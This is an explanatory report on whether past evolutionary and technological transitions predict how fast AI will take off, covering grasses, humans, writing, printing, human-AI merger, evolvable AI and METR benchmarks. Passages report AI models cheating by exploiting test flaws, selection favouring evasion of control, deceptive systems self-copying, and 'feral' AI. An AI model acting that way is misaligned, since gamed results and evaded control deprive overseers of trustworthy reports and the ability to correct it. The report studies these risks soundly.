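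*The stepwise rise of angiosperm‐dominated terrestrial ecosystems* puts the oldest known grass fossils at 113–101 million years ago. Strömberg (2011), in *Evolution of Grasses and Grassland Ecosystems*, describes fossils from India, about 66 million years old, that already belong to several modern subgroups, so Nautilus's date of 55 million years ago for the first grasses is too late. By about 50 million years ago grasses grew almost everywhere but were scarce wherever they grew. According to *Reconstructing Cenozoic grasslands in North America and western Eurasia*, grassland began to replace forest in the Great Plains and Türkiye about 25–20 million years ago. Grasses did not dominate open country worldwide until 16 million years ago at the earliest. The lag between the oldest known fossils and the first spread of grassland was therefore roughly 75–95 million years, and the rise to dominance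 took perhaps 5–20 million.

The rise was much faster in some places. In central Nepal, grasses went from 10–35% of the pollen to more than 90% between 8.5 and 6.5 million years ago.

Grasses with C4 photosynthesis, which works well in heat, drought and low carbon dioxide, had a second lag. The date of their origin is uncertain. *Atmosphere, ecology and evolution* reports that one molecular clock estimate of 25–32 million years ago may date a split between two groups of grasses that happened before C4 photosynthesis evolved. C4 grasses were present in the Great Plains about 23 million years ago, stayed at 12–34% of plant matter until 6.4 million years ago, and reached modern levels 2.5 million years ago. But parts of East Africa already had habitats dominated by C4 grasses 21–16 million years ago, so the length of the lag depended on where the grasses grew as well as on their capabilities.

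Strömberg estimates that grass-dominated habitats cover up to 40% of the land today, while *A 23‐million‐year record of morphological evolution within Neotropical grass pollen* puts the figure at more than a quarter. Both figures include cropland, so farming accounts for part of the grasses' present dominance.

### Humans

The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. Small groups left Africa more than 150,000 years ago, but most of the ancestry of people outside Africa today goes back to a dispersal about 60,000 years ago. People had reached Australia by 50,000 years ago and the Americas by 15,000 years ago at the latest. If dominance means living on every continent except Antarctica, the lag before humans began their rise was about 240,000 years, and the rise took about 45,000 years.

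Before farming began about 11,500 years ago, there were probably only a few million humans. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that humans and their domestic mammals together weighed about as much as all wild mammals in 1850, and now weigh more than ten times as much as wild mammals do. Measured by biomass, the lag before humans' rise lasted nearly 290,000 years and the rise itself more than 11,000.

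Robin and colleagues suggest that storing information outside the body, above all in writing, allowed humans to transform ecosystems. But farming began about 6,000 years before writing, so writing can explain only the later part of humans' rise to dominance.

Szathmáry lists human society with language as the transition, and that may be much younger than the species. Gillings and colleagues put the origin of language 100,000 years before writing. With that date, the lag before humans dispersed worldwide falls from 240,000 years to about 45,000. But speech leaves no fossils, so nobody knows when language began.

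### Writing and printing

Human inventions can also take a long time to catch on. Erwin told Nautilus that some patented inventions make no money for 10, 50 or 100 years. Writing took much longer to reach most people. Scribes in Mesopotamia were using it by about 3200 BC, mainly to keep accounts. In 1820 only about one adult in eight worldwide could read and write, and the share did not pass half until about 1950. The lag was therefore about 5,000 years, and the rise from an eighth of adults to half took about 130.

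Writing succeeded much sooner if success is measured by whether institutions depended on it. Mesopotamian temples and governments depended on written records within a few centuries of writing's invention, even though hardly anyone outside them could read.

Printing spread quickly if we count books. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. The economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated in 2009 that western Europe produced about 5 million manuscripts in the whole 15th century, but more than 12 million printed copies in its second half alone. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's press, most new books were printed rather than handwritten. But a mass readership developed only in the 19th century, with steam-powered presses, cheap newspapers and schooling.

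The date of onset also depends on the region. Chinese printers were using carved wooden blocks by about 700. According to the historian Joseph McDermott, printed books did not permanently overtake manuscripts in China until around the 16th century, about 800 years later.

### Whether lags shrink

The table adds the eukaryotes and digital storage to these cases. Where the dates are in dispute, it gives the range.

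| Case | Measure of dominance | Onset | Lag | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | Algae as main producers in the sea | 2,610–1,050 Ma | 250–1,810 million years | About 165 million years |
| Animals | Variety of body plans | 800–574 Ma | 36–262 million years | About 20 million years |
| Grasses | Cover in open country | 113–101 Ma | 75–95 million years | 5–20 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | Geographic range | 300,000 years ago | 240,000 years | 45,000 years |
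| *Homo sapiens* | Share of mammal biomass | 300,000 years ago | 290,000 years | 11,000 years |
| Writing | Share of adults who can read | 3200 BC | 5,000 years | 130 years |
| Printing in Europe | Share of new books | 1450 | About 20 years | About 30 years |
| Printing in Europe | Mass readership | 1450 | About 380 years | About 70 years |
| Digital storage | Share of stored information | 1948 | Just under 40 years | About 30 years |

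The lags shrink from hundreds of millions of years to decades, but they would shrink in almost any table like this, because it includes only cases that have already succeeded. An invention that is 5,000 years old and already dominant cannot have taken more than 5,000 years to become dominant. Something invented in 1900 that needs another thousand years to spread is missing from the table. Similarly, a survey of people born since 2000 who have already died would suggest that people now die very young.

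Several cases are close to this limit. Writing has existed for about 5,200 years and took about 99% of that time to reach half of all adults. Humans took more than 99% of their history to match the total weight of wild mammals.

The same limit can make it look as if lags shrink along with intervals. Suppose that each event is half as old as the one before. The interval before an event that happened *a* years ago is then

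2*a* − *a* = *a*

If the event already dominates, its time to dominance is also at most *a*. So in such a series, the time to dominance cannot exceed the interval before the event, even if the two are unrelated.

Some of the evidence still holds despite this objection. Printing could have taken almost 600 years to account for most new books, but it took 50. Cases like this show that a new information system does not need millions of years to become dominant, so we cannot simply assume that AI will take that long.

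The rises are also better evidence than the lags, because most of them are far shorter than they could have been. Writing could have risen slowly over 5,000 years, but it did most of its spreading in the last 130. The shortest biological rise, that of grasses in Nepal, took two million years, while the cultural rises took between a few decades and about a century. This difference is too large to be an artifact, and we should expect it if ideas spread by learning and genes by reproduction. The evidence for acceleration within culture is weaker, since digital storage took about as long to rise as printed books had five centuries earlier.

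The scaling premise is the stronger claim that the time a transition takes is proportional to the interval before it. If that were right, the ratio of the two would be roughly the same for every transition. The calculation below uses onsets of 3,400 million years ago for life, 1,650 million for eukaryotes and 750 million for animals. It leaves out grasses because they are not a transition.

| Case | Interval before | Time to dominance | Ratio |
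|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | 1,750 million years | 1,015 million years | 0.58 |
| Animals | 900 million years | 232 million years | 0.26 |
| *Homo sapiens* (biomass) | 750 million years | 0.3 million years | 0.0004 |
| Writing | 295,000 years | 5,150 years | 0.017 |
| Printing (new books) | 4,650 years | 50 years | 0.011 |
| Digital storage | 498 years | 67 years | 0.13 |

The largest ratio is more than a thousand times the smallest. If the latest interval is the 72 years from the first stored-program computer to GPT-3, the smallest ratio implies that large language models would dominate within about ten days of their onset, and the largest implies that they would take about 42 years. The three cultural cases alone give a range of nine months to ten years. GPT-3 is already six years old, so the shortest of these forecasts have failed. Cultural information systems do begin closer together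 and spread faster than biological ones, as the premise holds, but the ratios vary too much to predict takeoff speed from an interval.

The results also depend on which cases the table includes. It leaves out novelties that never led to much diversification, such as Jablonski's examples of the unusual bodies of flamingos and anteaters.

The time to dominance depends just as much on how dominance is measured. *What are patterns of rise and decline?* notes that researchers judge the success of fossil groups by the number of species, the share of sites they occupy or their geographic range. Animals did well on all three, but they make up less than 1% of the world's biomass, so by that measure they never became dominant. Changing the measure can change the time to dominance for writing and printing about tenfold. If we judge writing by its use in government and printing by its mass readership,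 each took a few centuries, and the apparent acceleration from one to the other disappears. No reasonable measure would close the gap between those few centuries and the tens of millions of years that animals and grasses took.

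## Whether AI belongs among the transitions, and how fast those who say so expect it to go

Even if all past transitions had spread at the same speed, they would help predict the speed of AI takeoff only if AI is the same kind of event, as both forecasts assume. The biologists who defend this assumption disagree about what the new transition is. Some mean digital information in general, some mean a merger of humans with AI, and some mean AI systems that evolve on their own. These processes could run at very different speeds, and most of the people who describe them don't estimate how fast they would go.

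### Digital information

Gillings and colleagues think a transition is already under way because digital information behaves like a hereditary system. Programs act on it much as cells act on genes, and some of it multiplies far more than the rest. Millions of people download some videos, for example, while nobody copies most posts. Gillings and colleagues expect biological and digital information eventually to compete, or to combine into a kind of superorganism in which each does part of the work, but they don't say when either would happen.

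Their one forecast with a date is that digital storage will match all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years. Each letter of DNA is one of four, so recording it takes two bits, and a byte can hold four letters. They cite an estimate that all the cells on Earth contain about 5.3 × 10^37 pairs of letters. Dividing by four to get bytes, and then by the amount of digital storage in 2014, gives the factor by which storage would have to grow:

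1.325 × 10^37 / (5 × 10^21) = 2.65 × 10^15

If storage grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years this takes is

ln(2.65 × 10^15) / ln(1 + g)

With g = 0.38, the top of the range that Gillings and colleagues give, catching up takes 35.5/0.322, or about 110 years. They also say that storage has doubled about every two and a half years, which is slower. At that rate, the required 51 or so doublings would take 128 years and finish in about 2142.

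The date depends even more on what we count. The total for DNA includes every copy in every cell, and a human body has trillions of cells with nearly the same genome. If we instead count one genome for each living person, the total is only about 10^19 bytes, and digital storage was already about 500 times larger in 2014. The crossing can therefore fall in the past or in the next century.

Storage is also unlikely to keep growing for that long. Gillings and colleagues say that continued growth will require more energy or a major technical advance. The material needed is also a problem. A 20-terabyte hard disk weighs about 0.7 kilograms, so storing as much information as the world's DNA holds would take disks weighing about six times as much as the Moon.

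Even if the 110-year estimate is right, it predicts when digital storage will match the storage in DNA, not when or how fast AI will take off. It counts all stored data equally, whether holiday videos or AI models. An AI system that fits on a few disks could transform the economy decades earlier, or digital storage could overtake DNA in a world that AI had hardly changed.

### A merger of humans and AI

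Some biologists count a change as a major transition only if it produces a new kind of individual, so a new way to store information does not qualify by itself. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks it very unlikely that humans will ever form colonies like those of bees. He finds it much easier to imagine humans and AI devices joining as unrelated partners, as two kinds of microbe did when they formed the eukaryotic cell. He calls such a transition "imminently realizable".

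For natural selection to act on a human and an AI device as a pair, pairs have to differ, reproduce and pass on their differences. Humans already do all three. The devices do not need to reproduce by themselves, because someone can copy the contents of the parents' device to one that they give to the child, much as families already hand down a phone with its apps and accounts. If a law required this copying, pairs that worked well together would leave more descendants. Rainey expects the partners to become so dependent on each other that they would eventually stay together without the law.

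He supports this with an experiment on bacteria. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put an equal mix of red and green cells into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mix, both colors survived, because selection among communities overrode competition among the cells inside them.

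Those 35 rounds took 70 days. At 28 years to a human generation, 35 rounds of selection on human–AI pairs would take almost a thousand years. Selection would also be weaker, since Rogers and McConnell discarded half of the communities in every round and nothing comparable happens to human families. Rainey says that selection would produce dependence "rapidly", but he doesn't give a number of years or generations. A government could impose the rule of inheritance within a few years, so the process might start soon, but each round of selection would still take a human generation.

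The devices can change much faster than their owners. Rainey considers the objection that hammers also shaped human evolution, and replies that a hammer can't learn from its user and respond in real time. People can come to rely on AI within a few years, but they can do that through habit, without any pair of person and device leaving more descendants than another. So even a society that depended completely on AI might not contain a new evolutionary individual.

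In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) develop the comparison with the eukaryotic cell, asking whether growing interdependence between humans and AI could lead to a similar merger. A press release on the paper from the science news service idw says the answer depends less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. If so, we cannot use the origin of eukaryotes to predict how fast humans and AI would merge, because there were no institutions to speed up or prevent that earlier merger.

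A merger also doesn't necessarily make anyone more capable. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) points out that a human and an AI could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without yet forming a single mind.

In his 2026 paper, Rainey adds that, unlike the partners in most earlier mergers, AI did not start out as an independent form of life but was made by humans. He calls a transition "autogenic" when the new part comes from inside the lineage that absorbs it. He has no complete example from the past. Duplicated genes come from inside a lineage, but they remain ordinary parts of the organism. Some cancers, such as the facial tumors of Tasmanian devils, become separate lineages. These tumors began as one animal's cells and now pass from animal to animal, but they harm their hosts instead of joining them.

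Rainey thinks an autogenic transition would be easy to miss, because the new part first appears as a product or a tool. If people recognize the transition only when it is nearly complete, it will look abrupt, even if AI took many generations to become part of how humans live and reproduce.

He also describes a possible transition that would not have to wait for human generations. Companies differ and compete, but they do not normally produce new companies that resemble them. If AI systems came to hold a company's routines, accumulated knowledge and methods for training staff, someone could copy those systems, hire new people and have a second company much like the first. Competition would favor the companies that produced the most copies, and these companies would keep the employees who complied best with the AI. A generation would last as long as it takes to set up a company. If that were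 two years, a figure used only for illustration, 35 generations would take 70 years. The speed of the transition therefore depends heavily on which unit reproduces.

### AI systems that evolve

Müller and colleagues write about AI that itself evolves, whether or not it merges with humans. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions in which people use it can undergo Darwinian evolution. They suggest that such systems could bring about a new major transition, but do not claim this has happened. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they name two conditions that AI has not met, because humans still maintain it and the policies of the companies that deploy it still limit how freely it can evolve.

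Müller and colleagues see evidence of a transition in the growing complexity of AI systems, in new ways of passing on what models have learned, and in teams of AI agents that act as a unit. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) doubts that these trends indicate one, because similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. It accepts that a new realm of intelligent life would qualify as a transition, as would a new kind of individual made up of humans and machines.

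Müller and colleagues are more confident that evolvable AI would evolve quickly. Developers can save what an AI system has learned and build it into every later copy, whereas a trained athlete's children do not inherit her training. Organisms also have to wait for random mutations, most of which are useless or harmful, but a language model could work out which change would help and write the code for it. AI systems can also take over parts that already work, as bacteria do when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. An AI system could take such parts from public software, or developers could merge two trained models. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming" in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, but he did not put a number on it.

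*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare evolution with and without these advantages. In the model, everyone in a generation faces the same conditions and chooses between two actions. One action succeeds and the other leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds in 80% of generations and the second in the other 20%, a lineage whose members all choose the first will die out as soon as that action fails. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is the one in which 80% of members choose the first action and 20% the second.

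Now suppose that conditions have just changed, so that nearly everyone belongs to an older lineage whose members split evenly between the two actions. The average advantage of the better lineage in each generation, measured as a logarithm, is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

It therefore gains on the older lineage by about 21% per generation. If it starts as one millionth of the population, it needs about ln(10^6)/0.193, or 72 generations, to reach half. If it starts as one trillionth, it needs about 143. Natural selection alone can thus take arbitrarily long if the best behavior is rare enough at the start.

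If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, members of the older lineage can move toward the better split themselves, so its rarity no longer matters. Adaptation is faster still if each individual can also produce several variants of itself, test them and keep the best. Lo and Zhao prove that the three kinds of evolution rank in this order when learning is effective enough. Each extra variant helps, but by less than the one before. In the most favorable case, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 to 1,000 only about triples it. On hard problems, the gain approaches a limit.

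This supports the claim that evolution would be faster in AI than in organisms, but the model measures speed in generations. The 72 generations in the example would take a day in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes and about 2,000 years in humans. They would take three days for small programs that a computer can test and replace every hour, and 36 years for large models that a company replaces every six months. Learning and design reduce the number of generations, but to estimate the time in years we also need to know how long it takes to build and test an AI system.

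Faster adaptation also isn't always progress. In a case Lo and Zhao consider, the test used to choose among variants measures the wrong thing. Producing more variants then brings the system to the wrong behavior sooner, while its scores keep rising. Natural selection acts on real outcomes, so it can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The speed and direction of AI evolution also depend on who does the selecting. Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans decide which AI systems count as successful and control which ones get copied, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal, and the systems that are best at persisting and spreading become common.

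Researchers already use breeding routinely. They have improved the instructions they give language models by varying them and keeping the ones that work best. The AutoML-Zero project evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and some of the core ideas of machine learning reappeared in them.

The best-known digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no other goal. Some programs soon evolved into parasites, which skipped resource-intensive steps in copying by using their neighbors' code. The neighbors evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Müller and colleagues conclude that we should expect cheating and manipulation wherever selfish copying goes uncontrolled.

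Different things would limit the speed of evolution in the two scenarios. A breeder has to test one generation before choosing the parents of the next, and thoroughly testing a powerful AI system can take much longer than copying it. Evolution could well be faster in an ecosystem, where nobody waits for test results and the main limit is how much computing power the systems can get.

But faster evolution in an ecosystem would not necessarily bring a faster takeoff. Tierra's parasites succeeded by doing less than their neighbors. AI systems that spread because they are hard to delete could do a lot of damage without being better at science or running a factory. Under Christiano's definition, which uses the growth of world output, they might even delay takeoff. Breeders instead select for useful work, so a breeder scenario could lead to a rapid takeoff even though each generation takes longer.

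Müller and colleagues worry that AI development could shift from something like breeding, where developers control the selection, to something like an ecosystem, where they don't. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but developers who select AI systems for intelligence may also be selecting for the ability to evade control.

### Whether AI is domesticated

Boudry thinks this danger is further off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he agrees that natural selection could produce selfish and aggressive machines, since it does not depend on what the evolving things are made of. But he argues that selection has this effect only under certain conditions, and that who controls reproduction matters most.

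Boudry had made the case at length in an earlier paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They argued that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents exert more control over it. AI companies choose which systems to keep and can choose docile and obedient ones, much as people did with dogs. Even fierce competition between companies need not favor selfish AI if customers prefer AI that does what they ask. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

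Boudry and Friederich's argument complicates using past transitions to predict the speed of AI. AI could evolve quickly largely because developers or the AI itself can foresee which changes will help and make them on purpose. But such foresight, they argue, also makes a process less Darwinian. So the faster AI evolves by design, the less it resembles the origin of eukaryotes or animals, and the weaker the case for putting it in the same reference class.

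In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by how they behave in tests, and tests are bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. They add that systems capable of deceiving people could gain the means to copy themselves. They cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves, though they say this ability did not come from evolution.

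They do not defend a particular date, and they say that people should state any time scale "with restrained confidence" because AI companies disclose so little and progress that feeds on itself is hard to predict.

The two sides could settle part of the dispute by agreeing on what to look for. Rana and Singh suggest asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist in those copies, and what produces the changes. They would also check which variants its surroundings favor, and whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. These checks could show that an AI lineage had begun to evolve, but not how soon it would transform anything, since the first animals would have passed the equivalent checks tens of millions of years before the Cambrian.

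### Where the speeds come from

Of the writers discussed here, only Gillings and colleagues give a number of years, which they calculated from the growth of the world's digital storage. The calculation doesn't assume that digital information is a major transition.

The same is true of the argument that AI will evolve faster than organisms. Lo and Zhao trace it to an essay that Farmer and Belin published in 1991, four years before Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book. Farmer and Belin argued that artificial organisms would evolve far faster than living ones because they would pass on acquired characteristics directly and innovate by design. These claims about software would be just as true if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology that humans always controlled, because its developers could still save what a system had learned, improve it on purpose and reuse working code.

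Only the speed of Rainey's merger depends on the theory of transitions. Under the theory, the new individual must reproduce as a whole, so if that individual is a person together with an AI, the merger can go no faster than human generations allow. That suggests it would take centuries at least. But this limit applies only to the merger, and AI could transform the world long before the merger was complete.

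## Why past transitions were slow, and which causes apply to AI

Rainey's merger of humans and AI would take centuries because each round of selection lasts a human generation. The argument from slow spread holds only if every transition shares a cause of delay, and long generations are an obvious candidate. The earlier cases suggest three other causes: a new kind of organism may lack a further innovation it needs to succeed, its surroundings may not yet suit it, or older competitors may hold the resources. AI could be delayed by a version of each, though not necessarily for as long.

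### Long generations

Natural selection works one generation at a time, so we can convert a lag in years into a number of generations and ask how long AI would take to go through as many. If early eukaryotes reproduced once a day, a lag of one billion years lasted

10^9 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^11 generations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If we round an AI generation to two months, there are six a year, and AI would need

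3.65 × 10^11 / 6 ≈ 61 billion years

That is more than four times the age of the universe. At one generation a second, AI would need about 11,600 years.

We could count internal models instead of public releases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, or one every five or six weeks. We could also count small programs that a computer tests and replaces every hour, or the individual adjustments a computer makes to a model's numbers during training. The table assumes one adjustment a second, for illustration.

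| What counts as a generation | Length | Time for 3.65 × 10^11 generations |
|---|---|---|
| New public model | 2 months | 61 billion years |
| Internal training run | 5–6 weeks | 35–42 billion years |
| Small program | 1 hour | 42 million years |
| Adjustment during training | 1 second | 11,600 years |

The answers differ by a factor of five million, and biology gives no reason to prefer any one. They all also assume that a generation of AI achieves as much as a generation of cells. Most daughter cells are nearly identical to their mothers, whereas developers change a model on purpose. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If AI became dominant in 20 years, with a new generation every two months, it would have only 120 generations, and each would have to achieve as much as three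 billion generations of cells. Nobody knows how demanding that is, because there is no common unit for measuring improvement in cells and AI models.

Even within biology, the number of generations a transition takes depends heavily on how strongly selection acts. In *Metaphors for Biology*, Clamons estimates that at one generation per second, the first multicellular organisms would have taken 26,000 years to evolve, or about 8 × 10^11 generations. In the yeast experiment described earlier, all ten populations formed multicellular clusters within about 400 generations, two billion times fewer. When Soviet breeders let only the friendliest silver foxes reproduce, half the population sought out people after 30 generations, whereas the median food crop took more than 1,400 generations to domesticate. Clamons concludes that the intensity of selection matters at least as much as the size of the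 change.

If long generations caused the lags, the lags should be more alike when counted in generations than in years, but they are far less alike. The eukaryotes' billion-year lag was about 4,000 times as long in years as the 240,000 years that *Homo sapiens* took to begin spreading worldwide. At 28 years per generation, humans went through only about 8,600 generations in that time, so the eukaryotes' lag was more than 40 million times as long in generations. Long generations limit how fast natural selection can work, but something else must have caused most of the delay.

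### Missing innovations

Richard Lenski's experiment on the bacterium *E. coli* shows on a small scale that evolution can be slow even when generations are short. His laboratory has grown twelve separate populations for more than 80,000 generations in a liquid containing citrate, which the bacteria initially could not eat. According to Clamons, only one population evolved the ability to eat it, after about 31,000 generations, and that ability depended on other mutations that had arisen about 6,000 generations earlier. The other eleven never acquired the right combination of mutations.

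Robin and colleagues similarly argue that the eukaryotic cell led to animals and plants only after sex, larger genomes and better control over genes had evolved. AI still lacks the necessary tools and work practices. A language model that can draft an insurance decision is of little use to an insurer until someone connects it to the company's records, finds a way to catch its mistakes and decides what the staff who used to draft the decisions will do.

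Electricity is the usual precedent. The economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how American factories first used it. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. But that required a new layout and often a new building. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900 and more than half by about 1920. If we count from 1882, when Edison's first power station in New York opened, the lag before this rise was a little under 20 years, and the rise took about 20.

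### Unready surroundings

Early algae may have had to wait for more phosphorus in the sea, and large animals for more oxygen. AI needs chips and electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and it expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030.

The sea changed over millions of years, without any organism planning it. Companies deliberately build chip factories and power stations, usually within a few years, and they build more when AI earns money. A shortage could still hold AI back for years or perhaps decades, but we can't estimate how long from the length of the eukaryotes' delay.

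Chips matter more for the rise than for the onset. A company can copy a finished model in minutes, but every copy needs a chip to run on, so the number of copies at work cannot grow faster than the supply of chips unless each copy needs less computing. Copies seem to be getting cheaper to run. If cost is roughly proportional to computing, OpenAI's figures imply that the same chips could do about three times as much of the tested work in November 2026 as in September. But this is OpenAI's own claim about one test, and the cost is unlikely to keep falling by two-thirds every 75 days for long.

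### Established competitors

If Lenton and Daines are right, cyanobacteria kept algae rare by using up the nutrients, until predators reduced the number of cyanobacteria. AI also competes with people and organizations that already do the work, and institutions and laws protect many of them. For example, only a licensed doctor may prescribe most drugs, however accurate a model's diagnoses are. A bank must be able to explain to its regulator why it refused a loan.

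Unlike cyanobacteria, a firm can adopt the new technology instead of losing to it. This could shorten the delay, because AI can spread without any firm going out of business. But people can also deliberately slow a transition, which cyanobacteria could not do. A legislature can forbid a use of AI across a whole country at once, and companies can agree to hold back, so the delay could also be longer. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

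Of the four causes, only long generations are inherent to evolution, and they explain the lags poorly. The other three depend on particular circumstances, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI. This is a reason to expect some delay, but it doesn't tell us how long the delay would be, because how long an organism waits for phosphorus doesn't predict how long a hospital waits for a change in the law.

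### The diffusion argument

The best-developed case for a long delay relies on the history of technology instead. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). They count electricity and the Internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

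Narayanan's slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that writes code. Early users try those products, and then people and organizations adapt how they work. Each stage has its own delays, and Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products. Tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. A model that succeeds nine times in ten may do very well on a test but be useless for booking flights, because one customer in ten could end up in the wrong city.

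Adapting takes longest because people have to change their habits and organizations have to change their rules. O'Reilly summarizes the view that technological change moves at the pace of adoption, which economic, social and infrastructure factors limit. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying AI from relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

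However, AI may be able to do some of the adapting itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. An AI system might write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and work out a better way to organize the office. If it could use a computer as well as an employee does, a company might not need to reorganize before giving it work. AI that automated research could also invent missing tools faster, including better chips and cheaper sources of power.

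Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this confuses development with deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because AI affects society only when people use it and many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A more capable model still cannot shorten a trial in which doctors must wait five years to see which patients survive, and it cannot give itself permission to drive a truck.

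The disagreement is largely about how much of the delay consists of work. If a transition is slow because nobody has written the software or drawn up the new procedure, more capable AI should speed it up. If the obstacle is a law, a lack of trust or a physical process that takes a fixed time, AI can help only indirectly, such as by making a legal change worth more to voters. Electrification faced mostly the first kind of obstacle and still took decades, but people had to do all the work themselves.

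### What AI can do

The most widely cited measure of AI's progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each AI agent, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to that human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent can work unsupervised.

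The time horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that long. For models released up to early 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted far better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

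Individual measurements are very imprecise. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In March, METR (2026) explained that fixing a mistake in the statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

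METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results for a new set of tests. Newsroom America reports that the set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

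On real work inside AI companies, the horizons are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his account, estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

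OpenAI's agents have improved faster at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long. Agents that succeed a third of the time can be valuable to researchers who can check their work, but they are much less useful to people who can't. This is one reason agents can become capable of a task well before they are widely used for it.

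### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Money, chips and researchers have all been increasing, so a doubling time of a few months does not by itself imply that AI is causing the progress. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to separate these causes, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

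The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to The Indian Express, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone.

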